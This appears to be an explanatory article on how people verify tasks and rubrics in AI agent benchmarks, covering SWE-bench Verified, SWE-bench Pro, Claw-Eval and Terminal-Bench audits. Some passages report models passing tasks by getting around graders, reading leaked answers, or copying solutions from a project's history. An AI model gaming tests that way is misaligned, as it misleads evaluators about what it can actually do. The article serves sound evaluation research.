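# Human-verified tasks and fine-grained rubrics in AI agent benchmarks

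## What is a rubric-scored agent benchmark?

An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks that researchers give to an AI system to measure how much work it can finish on its own. The tasks take many steps, such as fixing a faulty program or helping an airline customer who wants a refund that the ticket may not allow. In a rubric-scored benchmark, the builders write a rubric for each task that lists the separate requirements for success. A grader decides which requirements the system met, and a formula turns those decisions into a score.

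### The parts of a test

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, over many steps, to reach a goal. For example, it might open a file, read the contents and use them to choose its next action. The model only proposes actions. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, carries out the actions and records what happens. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems for digital work, counts the harness as part of the agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, notes that testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. The same model may well get a different score in a different harness.

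The environment is everything the agent can act on, such as files, a mailbox or a customer database. Builders often use a mock version so that mistakes harm nobody and every attempt can start from the same state. A task consists of an instruction, a starting environment and the conditions for success. One attempt at a task is a run. A grader decides whether a run met a condition, and can be a short program, a person or another language model.

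Take an invented task, small enough to do sums on. A company gives an agent its accounts, its customer records and a mail program, and tells it to chase the overdue invoices. The rubric has seven items, and the weights show how much each one counts:

| Rubric item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Find the overdue invoices | 2 |
| Leave out disputed accounts | 2 |
| Compute the amounts with late fees | 2 |
| Draft one email per customer | 1 |
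| Write suitable emails | 1 |
| Log each contact | 1 |
| Save a summary sheet | 1 |

The weights add up to 10. Under a separate safety rule, the agent must not send anything without approval. This rule has no weight because an agent shouldn't earn points just for following it.

A multiple-choice question has one right letter that a program can look up, but two competent clerks given the same agent task would write different emails and lay out different summary sheets, and both could be right. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, trace the difficulty to two features of agent tasks. The setup includes an environment and tools as well as a question, so more can be wrong with it. The result is unstructured (text, code, edited files), so the builders have to design a check specially for it.

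Longer tasks are harder to score. If the agent misreads a due date early on, the mistake can carry over into the amount, the email, the log and the summary sheet, so the agent may fail one rubric item or five because of a single error. Agents also vary from run to run, so one success is weak evidence about the next attempt. Sometimes they find solutions that nobody planned for. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model got the customer a better result than the intended solution would have, but it failed the test as written.

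### Items, evidence and agreement

A rubric item is one separately gradable requirement that a run either meets or does not. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do research for daily life and work, has 4,014 rubric items, an average of 19.8 per task. Papers use the terms differently. *LifeSearch* uses "rubric" for a single requirement, while *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) uses it for the whole list and calls each entry a "criterion". Some grading is also not yes-or-no. In *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of complex workflows, each criterion has score levels from 0 to 4.

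Six of the seven items in the invoice rubric are deterministic checks, meaning that code can score them. A program can compare the agent's list of overdue invoices with the correct list, recompute the late fees and count the drafts. The remaining item, whether an email is suitable, is a judged item, which a person or a language model must score.

Benchmark designers also choose what the grader sees. Outcome grading uses only the final answer, file or system state. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Trajectory grading also uses the recorded steps. For the invoice task, the final state is enough to show whether the summary sheet exists. It may not be enough to show whether the agent followed the approval rule, because a folder of sent emails can look the same whether or not the agent waited for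 approval before sending them.

Benchmark builders disagree about how much of an agent's trajectory to grade. Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate, and it generally prefers to grade what the agent produced. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), which relies heavily on recorded steps, raises the opposite concern that a grader that sees only the output can hardly tell honest work from fabrication or a shortcut. These positions are closer than they sound, because Anthropic objects to prescribing a route. Checking that an agent did not commit a forbidden act, such as sending something without approval, doesn't penalize it for taking an unexpected route.

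When people or models judge items, two graders may reach different verdicts. Raw agreement is the share of items on which they reach the same one. Ye and colleagues compared their model judges' scores with human scores on 300 items and found that they matched exactly on 95%.

Raw agreement is easy to read, but it can flatter. Suppose (more invented numbers) that two graders each read the same 100 emails and each reject ten. Only five of the rejected emails are the same. The graders agree on 85 good emails and 5 bad ones, so their raw agreement is 90%, even though each of them disputes half of the other's rejections. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

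$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both graders gave verdicts at random, at their usual rates. Each grader accepts 90% of the emails, so $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and kappa is $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *AgencyBench* (2026), another agent benchmark, reports a kappa of 0.93 between its human and model graders on 50 tasks. That figure and the 95% from *Claw-Eval* measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which judge is better.

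### Two ways for a task to be wrong

Graders can agree perfectly on how to score a bad task. Human verification is review by people, before or after release, of whether a task is clear, solvable and fairly graded. Such a review should protect two conditions that Zhu and colleagues define in their paper introducing the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of guidelines. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. It can fail because an agent without the ability finds a shortcut, or because a capable agent faces an impossible task. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. It can fail because the grader passes bad work or rejects good work.

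Their example of failed task validity is τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to refuse. But an agent that returned nothing also passed those tasks, which gave it a score of 38% on the airline tasks. Their example of failed outcome validity is SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of programming tasks where an incorrect fix can still pass the tests.

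The boundary between flaws in the task and flaws in the grader is not very sharp. In their detailed findings, Zhu and colleagues list the τ-bench flaw under outcome checks instead, which seems just as reasonable because the grader accepts an untouched database as proof of a correct refusal. In practice, it matters that somebody looks for both problems. Suppose none of the disputed accounts in the invoice task had an overdue invoice. An agent that never looked for disputes would then pass the second item because of a flaw in the task. If the check on the summary sheet only looked for a file with the right name, an empty sheet would pass because of a flaw in the grader.

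### From unit tests to expert rubrics

The first widely used agent benchmarks for programming did not need rubrics, because software comes with tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with the tests from the developers' own solutions. A model solved a problem only if its repair applied cleanly and every test passed. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. This scoring is easy to repeat, but a repair that fails one test gets the same zero as no repair at all. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) allowed partial credit by splitting 175 office tasks in a simulated software firm into checkpoints worth points.

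Large expert rubrics followed in 2025 with *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which has 8,316 gradable requirements for replicating 20 machine-learning papers, written with those papers' authors. Most other professions still had little coverage. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched tasks from 43 benchmarks to American occupations and found them heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of employment. Legal work accounted for 0.3% of the examples. They attribute the imbalance largely to builders favouring work that is easy to specify and verify. Rubrics make it possible to grade other kinds of work, though they take a lot of expert time, and they spread quickly during 2026. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate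 lawyers. *BankerToolBench* (2026) drew on 502 current and former investment bankers, and most of its tasks have more than 100 criteria. Harvey, a legal AI company, released over 1,200 legal tasks with over 75,000 criteria, or roughly 60 per task. For *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts from eight professional domains took part in a process that covered 32,274 criteria on 1,051 candidate tasks.

### Claw-Eval, a typical current design

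*Claw-Eval*, from April 2026, combines most of these practices. It has 300 human-verified tasks and 2,159 rubric items, an average of 7.2 per task. Ye and colleagues built it to address three weaknesses they saw in earlier benchmarks: many graders checked only the output, few benchmarks tested safety rules or recovery from technical failures during ordinary work, and most covered a single kind of job. To cover a wider range, *Claw-Eval* includes 161 practical workflows, many of them in mock email, scheduling or customer-record systems, and 101 tasks that involve video, images, documents or code that produces something visual. The other 38 tasks are professional consultations, in which a simulated user holds back key facts until the agent asks the right questions.

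Each run has three phases. The harness first prepares a fresh, isolated workspace and starts any mock services outside it. The agent then works only through tools. The harness adds the grading scripts and reference answers only after the agent stops, so the agent can't read them. The graders see a trace of the agent's steps, the services' own logs of the requests they received, and a snapshot of the final state. In the invoice task, the mail service's log would show that an email was sent even if the agent never mentioned it. Some rubric items are deterministic checks, and a model judge scores the others. Because an agent's results vary between runs, Ye and colleagues run each task three times and report the share of tasks the agent passes at least once and the share it passes every time.

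"Human-verified" here means that a second author reviews the task, the environment and the rubric for mistakes and leaked answers. The builders then try the task on several leading models to see whether the environment works, the rubric separates good runs from bad ones, and the difficulty is sensible. They revise or remove whatever fails. This process is useful, but it is a weaker check than having a panel of outside specialists do every task themselves. The builders wrote 250 of the tasks from scratch and took the other 50 from existing benchmarks, keeping the original prompts and scoring criteria.

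Ye and colleagues call the rubric items in *Claw-Eval* fine-grained. An average of 7.2 items per task is finer than a single pass-or-fail verdict, but rather coarse by the standards of 2026. *DuMateBench* averages 11.5 criteria per task, and most tasks in *BankerToolBench* have more than ten times as many items as the average *Claw-Eval* task.

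## How do people check tasks before release?

Before a task is released, reviewers check that the request is clear, that the task can be done with the files and tools provided, and that the environment works. They also check that the reference answer is correct, that the grader doesn't reject good solutions, and that the agent can't find the answer somewhere.

If the request in the invoice task doesn't say whether an invoice due today is overdue, two careful agents can produce different lists. For *I-PTC* (2026), a study of agents that call their tools by writing code, two authors checked every task for gaps like this, such as a missing tie-breaker or an unstated time zone. A reviewer of the invoice task would also confirm that the files contain the late-fee rate, the mail program starts, the builders' reference amounts are correct, and a summary sheet with its columns in another order still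 passes.

Leaks are easier to overlook. Zhu and colleagues describe one in KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, where the harness left the correct answers in the chip's memory and an agent's program could read them. *DuMateBench* reconstructs tasks from real requests that an agent has already handled. The workspace may therefore still hold files that the earlier agent made, and the task may include requirements that came from that agent's answer rather than from the user. Reviewers check for both problems and discard any task they can't repair without changing the user's request.

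### SWE-bench Verified

In the best-known checking campaign, from August 2024, OpenAI examined the programming tasks in SWE-bench. It wanted to use them to track how well its models could work on their own, but suspected that some were close to impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function accepted an option called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether this was a misunderstanding. An agent with only that message might reasonably make the option work, or remove it. The project's developers instead added a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature will be removed. The test passed only if the code raised that warning in the developers' exact words, which they had settled in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

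To find such tasks, OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 of them with great care and used these as an entrance test for reviewers. Ninety-three software developers with Python experience then screened 1,699 tasks, drawn at random from the full set. Each developer read the problem as the agent would see it, then the original fix and its tests. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked whether the description was clear enough for a meaningful attempt, and whether every reasonable solution would pass. The developers answered both questions with a severity label:

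| Label | Problem description | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear what a solution requires | Cover all possible solutions |
| 1 | Some blanks, but one sensible reading | May miss some unusual solutions |
| 2 | Vague, with room for ambiguity | May miss perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad or aimed at something else |

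The instructions include the scikit-learn task as an example of a description rated 2 and tests rated 3. The developers also explained each label in writing and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the fix, and they could flag any other serious problem.

Three developers labelled each task separately, and OpenAI kept the most severe label on each question, so a 2 or 3 from any one developer was enough to remove a task. Descriptions were underspecified in 38.3% of the tasks, and 61.1% had tests that might unfairly reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other reasons, so at least 31% must have had both faults. Roughly 540 tasks remained. To get a final set of 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take more than an hour, then chose the rest at random.

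With the best open-source harness, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 16% of the original set and 33.2% of the verified one. The score may have risen simply because the verified set was easier. Reviewers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the verified ones.

OpenAI replied by comparing scores within bands of estimated difficulty. If an agent solves 30% of short tasks and 10% of long ones, raising the share of short tasks in a benchmark from 50% to 80% lifts its overall score from 20% to 26%, but its score within each band stays the same. This is roughly what happened with SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset that its builders made easier on purpose. On SWE-bench Verified, scores also rose within the bands, most clearly in the two shortest, which held most of the tasks. One would expect this if impossible tasks had been scattered through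 all the bands.

The argument is good, though not airtight. The bands are wide, and reviewers may have been quicker to flag the more intricate tasks within each one, which would also raise the scores. OpenAI ran each harness only once, too. But losing the longest tasks can't explain a doubling. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of them, cutting their share from 22% to 9% would have lifted a score of 16% only to about 19%. (A shift between the two shorter bands could have added something to that.)

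OpenAI's review was much better at finding tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work. OpenAI told reviewers to look for details in the tests that a solver could not have known. Reviewers could report a test that accepted a wrong fix only by marking it "too broad" or listing it under other problems. They also judged each task while looking at the original fix and did not have to solve the task themselves. Later audits found that faulty tasks had passed the review.

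### The price of a strict panel

OpenAI admitted that its filter was probably overzealous. Some invented rates show what the rule buys and what it costs. Suppose that each reviewer catches a real flaw 60% of the time, and that reviewers err independently of one another. A flaw then survives only if all three miss it, so the chance of catching it is

$$1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936$$

Suppose too that each reviewer wrongly flags a sound task 10% of the time. A sound task stays in only if all three leave it alone, so the share of sound tasks lost is

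$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$$

The table compares this rule with two gentler ones, for a pool in which 40% of the tasks are flawed:

| Rule for removing a task | Flawed tasks caught | Sound tasks lost | Flawed share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer flags it | 60% | 10% | 22.9% |
| At least two of three flag it | 64.8% | 2.8% | 19.4% |
| Any one of three flags it | 93.6% | 27.1% | 5.5% |

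A majority vote among three reviewers catches hardly more flaws than one reviewer working alone, but it rejects fewer sound tasks. The strict rule made sense for OpenAI, which had a large pool of tasks and wanted confidence in those that remained. Losing a quarter of the sound tasks would do much more harm to a benchmark of a hundred tasks that experts wrote by hand. Unusual tasks are probably lost more often than routine ones, because they give reviewers more to object to.

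The assumption that reviewers judge independently is weak, because reviewers who follow the same instructions are likely to share blind spots. If each catches 60% of the flaws and all three always reach the same verdict, the panel also catches only 60%. Real panels vary in how much their verdicts overlap. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark on whether agents know when not to act, had three annotators review a sample of tasks. They judged 96%, 94% and 98% of the tasks to be well designed, but only 89% were accepted by all three, so a single annotator's approval rate would have made the tasks look better than the panel's did. The annotators almost never objected to the same task, since their twelve flags per hundred tasks fell on eleven different tasks. Independent verdicts would have produced nearly the same result, with 88.4% of tasks accepted by all three. These figures don't show whether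 the flags were mostly false alarms or each annotator missed flaws that the others saw.

### Repairing tasks instead of discarding them

Builders with few tasks usually try to fix flawed ones rather than discard them. For *AgencyBench*, 20 experts wrote 138 tasks along with their rubrics and scoring scripts. A separate panel of four then checked that each task had an accurate description, sensible difficulty and a correctly configured environment. If any reviewer objected, the task was revised and reviewed again until all four agreed to include it. At the rates assumed above, four independent reviewers would catch 97.4% of flawed tasks and object to 34.4% of sound ones, but here a mistaken objection leads to another round of work rather than the loss of the task.

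The drawback is that final approval becomes uninformative. Every released task has 100% approval because release required it, and reviewers can come to agree out of fatigue or politeness as well as because the tasks improved. The first-round verdicts are more informative. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes a set of 89 command-line tasks whose builders removed details from the instructions and supplied them in a separate hint. Four computer scientists each answered five questions about every task, and a "no" or "unsure" to any question meant the task failed with that reviewer. Only 29 tasks passed with all four reviewers, and three failed with all four. Reviewers complained most about the hints, often because a hint did not match the removed details.

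The first author then revised each disputed task and sent it back to the reviewers who had objected, until they were satisfied. This saves time, but a revision can introduce a new fault that reviewers who approved the old version wouldn't see.

### Solving the task instead of reading it

A reviewer who has seen the answer can easily follow its reasoning and miss an error. In *DataSpace*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in 410 data-analysis tasks, where an agent has to combine evidence from databases, documents and videos into a table. Two reviewers from a pool of 11 experts solved each task with only the question and the files. They submitted a table and pointed to the row, page or moment in a video that supported it. They saw the reference answer only after the review software had locked their own.

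Each expert then separately wrote the settings the grader should use, such as how to round a number and whether row order matters. The task passed if both experts confirmed the reference answer and their settings were identical. Otherwise, they discussed the evidence, someone made the smallest repair that would resolve the conflict, and the same two experts independently checked the new version. Tasks on which the experts never agreed were excluded.

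In the invoice task, this method would quickly expose an answer key with the wrong late-fee rate, because both people would get the same total and it would differ from the key. If they returned different lists, that would show the request was ambiguous. The method won't catch a misreading that both experts share with the builder. It works best for tasks with one right answer. Two people will write different emails to the same customer, and a reviewer can learn very little about the task from the difference.

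The method is also slow. Two annotators completed each of the 108 long computer tasks in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. If every task took that long, two passes through the set would take about 346 hours, excluding repairs. Reading tasks is much faster. Annotators for *GroundAct* (2025), a benchmark of actions in simulated environments, spent three to four minutes on each scenario. They first had to reach a kappa of at least 0.75 against the builders' settled answers, and then each reviewed about 720 scenarios, which took roughly 42 hours per person.

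Published budgets tend to leave out human labour. Li and colleagues put the language model costs of building a *DataSpace* task at about $0.92 for generating documents and $0.58 for a video. Those figures exclude the two experts, who almost certainly cost many times more.

When people fail a task, it isn't obvious what to conclude. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent through a working day in a simulated company, and 54 professionals did some of the same tasks. Professionals working alone fully passed only 6.2% of their workdays. But they were new to the company, and the simulated clock ran eight times faster than real time, so the low pass rate is weak evidence that the tasks were unfair. The professionals' explanations are more useful. They gave reasons for missing 286 requirements, and for 204 of these they thought they would, or probably would, have met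 the requirement in their own job. These are self-reports, but they suggest that most of the requirements were reasonable and the conditions were hard.

### Reference solutions and planted mistakes

Builders can automate some checks and run them as often as they like. Zhu and colleagues recommend providing a reference solver, a script that carries out the builders' own solution in the real environment and submits the result to the grader. If the reference solution fails, the environment, the solution or the grader is broken. Another check submits nothing and confirms that the grader rejects it, which would have exposed the empty-response flaw in τ-bench.

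Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, show how much these controls matter. They studied the production records of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line work, and singled out 125 tasks that no agent had honestly solved. On a leaderboard, all 125 look equally hard. The evidence behind them differed a great deal:

| What the records showed | Tasks |
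|---|---|
| The reference solution worked, and no known fault explained the failures | 78 |
| Too little evidence that the task was solvable | 21 |
| The reference solution failed | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| The task was passable, but only by getting around the grader | 4 |

So more than a third of the seemingly hardest tasks were not evidence that current agents can't do them. The 78 good candidates aren't certain either, since 53 had only one recorded run of the reference solution.

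A reference solution is useful for finding broken tasks but almost no help in finding tasks that reject other valid solutions. Even if it passes every time, it proves only that the grader accepts one solution. The scikit-learn test accepted the developers' own fix. Every task in SWE-bench came with a real fix that passed the tests, but the reviewers still found that 61.1% of the tasks might reject other valid fixes.

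Builders can also plant mistakes to test whether the grader catches them. Barres and colleagues required a correct workday to pass all of a task's checks. They then wrote about seven deliberately wrong workdays per task, 690 in total, and each had to fail the checks it was designed to fail. For 92.8% of the checks, at least one wrong workday failed the check. For the invoice task, a builder might plant a run that does everything else correctly but emails a customer with a disputed account. If the item "leave out disputed accounts" still passes, the check isn't working.

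However, builders can plant only the mistakes they think of, and a check can reliably catch a mistake that is unfair to penalize. After the tasks had passed these automatic controls, a quality-control team on the same benchmark rated checks for fairness. The team judged the check fair in 501 of 562 ratings. The other 61 ratings concerned checks that worked as designed but seemed doubtful to a reviewer. The researchers fixed the problems that the review found.

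### Pilot runs and sample audits

In a pilot run, the builders let agents attempt the task and look for results that don't make sense. Zhu and colleagues suggest that if agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult ones, there may be a shortcut. Someone then has to read the records of the attempts, because the score alone can't distinguish a hard task from a broken one. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues describe a task where all 18 attempts ended in technical failure before the agent had done any real work. It scored 0%, the same as a task that agents had attempted 33 times and whose reference solution worked.

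Pilots help builders find solutions they hadn't considered. *OSWorld 2.0* reviewed runs from several leading models for this reason, looking for both invalid solutions that passed and valid ones that failed. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the stops along the way, a driving route can earn credit. A strict formatting check might fail an answer that any user would accept. But pilots reveal only what the tested agents try, so a stronger model may later find a valid solution or a loophole that they didn't.

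According to Terminal-Bench 3's records, checking 639 scored tasks with agents cost $105,933, or about $166 per task. This covers ordinary test runs and deliberate attempts to cheat.

Pilot runs can bias a benchmark if builders use them to choose tasks as well as to debug them. Coding agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks for *CoworkerBench*. An automatic filter passed 510 to the researchers, who accepted 100. On every accepted task, at least one of four pilot models had failed at least once. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour models outside the pilot, since nobody selected tasks for being hard for those models.

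*Claw-Eval* used pilots mainly for debugging. Each task's author first defined the ability to be tested, the prompt, the tools and a draft scoring plan. Builders then made the environment and turned the plan into rubric items, before the review and pilot runs. Separately, Ye and colleagues audited the rubrics of 180 tasks with judged items. Two auditors per task checked whether the rubric matched the ability the task was meant to test, whether it covered the main conditions for success, and whether the grader would have the evidence it needed.

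| Task group | Tasks audited | Matched the ability | Adequate coverage | Grounded in evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General workflows | 100 | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Video, images, documents and visual code | 50 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Consultations | 30 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| All | 180 | 94.4% | 96.1% | 97.2% |

Ten rubrics didn't match the intended ability, seven had gaps in coverage, and five relied on evidence the grader would not have. Most of the other faults were vague boundaries for partial credit or items with unclear scope. These are good results for a process with one main reviewer per task. But they cover only tasks with judged items, so they provide little evidence about tasks graded entirely by code.

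An audit of a sample estimates how common a fault is, but it does not find the faults in the unsampled tasks. *TerminalWorld* (2026) automatically turned recordings of people's command-line sessions into 1,530 tasks, and three of its authors audited 150 of them. Automatic generation can produce a task that differs from what the person in the recording was trying to do, so each author first read the recording and wrote down the person's aim in one sentence, and only then looked at the generated task. They judged 92.7%, 90.0% and 88.7% of the tasks faithful to that aim. In some of the others, a minor step had replaced the main goal. If the sample is typical, about 110 to 170 of the 1,530 tasks had lost their original purpose, most of them outside the sample.

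Some faults appear only after review. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) re-examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark. They found that 28 of its 89 tasks needed repair, although the tasks had gone through human review, model-assisted auditing and attempts to cheat the graders. Twelve of the 28 needed repair because something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed after release. Eight had problems with the environment, often because the task's author had set the memory or time limit too close to what the reference solution needed. Reviewers can't predict how a website will change, but they can check whether a task depends on one and whether the reference solution runs well within the memory and time limits.

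## How many faulty tasks survive human checking?

In the best-documented case, SWE-bench Verified, at least about one task in six was faulty despite human checking. OpenAI produced the set in 2024 through a strict three-developer review. In the six months to February 2026, the best score on it rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which could mean that the models had stalled or that the remaining tasks were bad. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tried to find out.

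### The second look at SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI picked out the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. More than half of the tasks had material flaws (the task counts here follow from the percentages):

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
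|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details the description doesn't give | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any material flaw | 59.4% | 82 |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too strict. A user wanted the tool's diagrams to show the types that programmers write into their code. The developers' solution happened to include a new helper function called "get_annotation", and the tests load that function by name, although it isn't in the task description. An agent can make the diagrams show the types correctly and still fail, because without that function the tests crash before they check anything.

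One task from sympy, a mathematics library, describes only one of the three problems its tests cover. The developers had fixed all three, which were in the same function, in a single change. OpenAI saw models fix the described problem correctly and then fail because of the other two.

OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 struggled with them. Broken tasks are more common in such a group, so the 59.4% figure is a poor guide to the rest of the benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Of the 362 tasks outside the audit, probably few have tests that reject most good solutions, since o3 could hardly have solved such tasks consistently. But an audit of failures will mostly miss tests that accept bad solutions, because the model appears to solve those tasks.

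Even as a minimum, 16.4% is high for a set that three people had checked. In the invented example above, 5.5% of the tasks that a strict panel kept were flawed. That share would rise to 16.4% if each reviewer caught only about 40% of flaws instead of 60%, or if the reviewers often missed the same ones. Both seem plausible. A reviewer who has just read the developers' fix may not notice that the solver was never told the name of the helper function in it. The 2024 review also deliberately kept tasks whose tests might miss some unusual solutions, and later reviewers may have judged some of those tasks more harshly.

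The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lower error rate of 5–10%, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on how it runs the benchmark. The page now carries the label "Flawed". Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers.

### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of the flaws and partly because every leading model it tested had been trained on some of the tasks or solutions. It instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks, also taken from the history of real software projects.

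An objection titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared the next day on the forum LessWrong. It describes an audit of 100 random tasks using Anthropic's model Claude, and mainly criticizes tests that barely check the requested feature. In one task, people should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. In another, the benchmark copied a bug from the original project. The tests expect the condition "is not one of" to behave like "is one of", so a correct solution fails.

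OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from mid-2026, largely supports the complaint that the set was unreliable. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times, exploring the project's code, running its tests and looking into why models had failed, and a researcher then made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis.

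The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a typical case, in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two.

### How a model can pass a broken task

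By then the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, scores should apparently have stopped at 70%.

If every broken task were impossible to pass, no model could score higher than the share of sound tasks, which is 65.9% on the engineers' count. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have gained at least 14.4 points from broken tasks, which means it passed at least 42% of them. On the agents' count, it must have gained at least 7.7 points by passing at least 28% of the broken tasks.

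Weak tests account for some of these points, because they can let incomplete solutions pass. In 9.4% of all tasks, weak tests were the problem the engineers chose most often. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, 5 of the 14.4 points would remain unexplained. The agents' figures leave a similar gap, with weak tests in 4.1% of tasks and 7.7 points to explain.

Reviewers may have wrongly judged some of the remaining tasks to be faulty. In the others, the model must have met requirements it was never given. A model can sometimes guess these, since function names tend to follow a project's conventions, and it may also remember the project's code from training. Some models looked up the answer. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, after finding that models copied solutions from the project's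 recorded history of changes.

### Why the same flaws matter more at higher scores

Suppose that a share $f$ of a benchmark's tasks are faulty in a way that makes good work fail, and that a model scores $s$. The model fails $1 - s$ of the tasks, so the faulty tasks can account for at most this share of its failures:

$$\frac{f}{1 - s}$$

With $f$ at 16.4%, as in SWE-bench Verified, the result depends heavily on the score:

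| Score | Tasks failed | Most that the known faulty tasks could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 33.2% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 66.8% | 25% of failures |
| 74.9% (best in mid-2025) | 25.1% | 65% of failures |
| 80.9% (best in early 2026) | 19.1% | 86% of failures |

In 2024, faulty tasks could explain only a minority of a model's failures. By 2026, although the tasks had not gotten worse, faulty tasks could explain up to 16.4 of the 19.1 points still missing from a perfect score. A one-point lead at the top of the table is only five tasks, and two models could easily differ by that much because one guesses more helper function names correctly.

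The 16.4 points are an upper bound on the effect of the flaws OpenAI found, because they are calculated as if the best model failed all 82 flawed tasks. It probably didn't, since OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82, and if the top-scoring system did equally well, the flawed tasks would lower its score by 10.2 points and account for about 53% of its failures. Failing a flawed task also doesn't prove that the flaw was to blame, because an agent whose solution to the pylint task didn't work would have failed a fair test too.

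### Bad work that passes

OpenAI's first audit looked only at tasks that a model had trouble with, but other researchers examined the passes. Zhu and colleagues cite a figure of 5.2% for SWE-bench Verified from *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). *UTBoost* used a language model to write extra tests for each task and ran them on both the developers' fix and the agents' fixes. When an agent's fix behaved differently from the developers' fix, two of the researchers worked out why.

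They found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, or 5.2%. People sometimes mistake this figure for the share of passing fixes that are wrong. On those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 fixes that had passed were wrong, or 15.7%.

In one task, a program fits a curve to pairs of numbers, some of which are missing. The original test removes both numbers of a pair. An agent's fix handled that case but crashed when only one number was missing. The invoice task would have the same weakness if its fee check used only customers with a single overdue invoice, because an agent that never added up several invoices would still pass.

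Researchers have found more incorrect fixes among those that pass a benchmark's tests when they have checked more thoroughly. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied three coding agents' fixes on SWE-bench, which runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing fixes failed. They then used a language model to write tests that would distinguish an agent's fix from the developers' own, and found that 29.6% of passing fixes behaved differently. Because a fix can behave differently and still be correct, they inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 28.6% certainly incorrect. Projected onto all passing fixes, this means about 11% were wrong, which would have raised the agents' scores by around 6 points.

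In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, and then to write new tests to catch them. They applied the stronger tests to 11,041 passing fixes from the 30 leading agents and rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which dropped it to fifth place. Scores also fell by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

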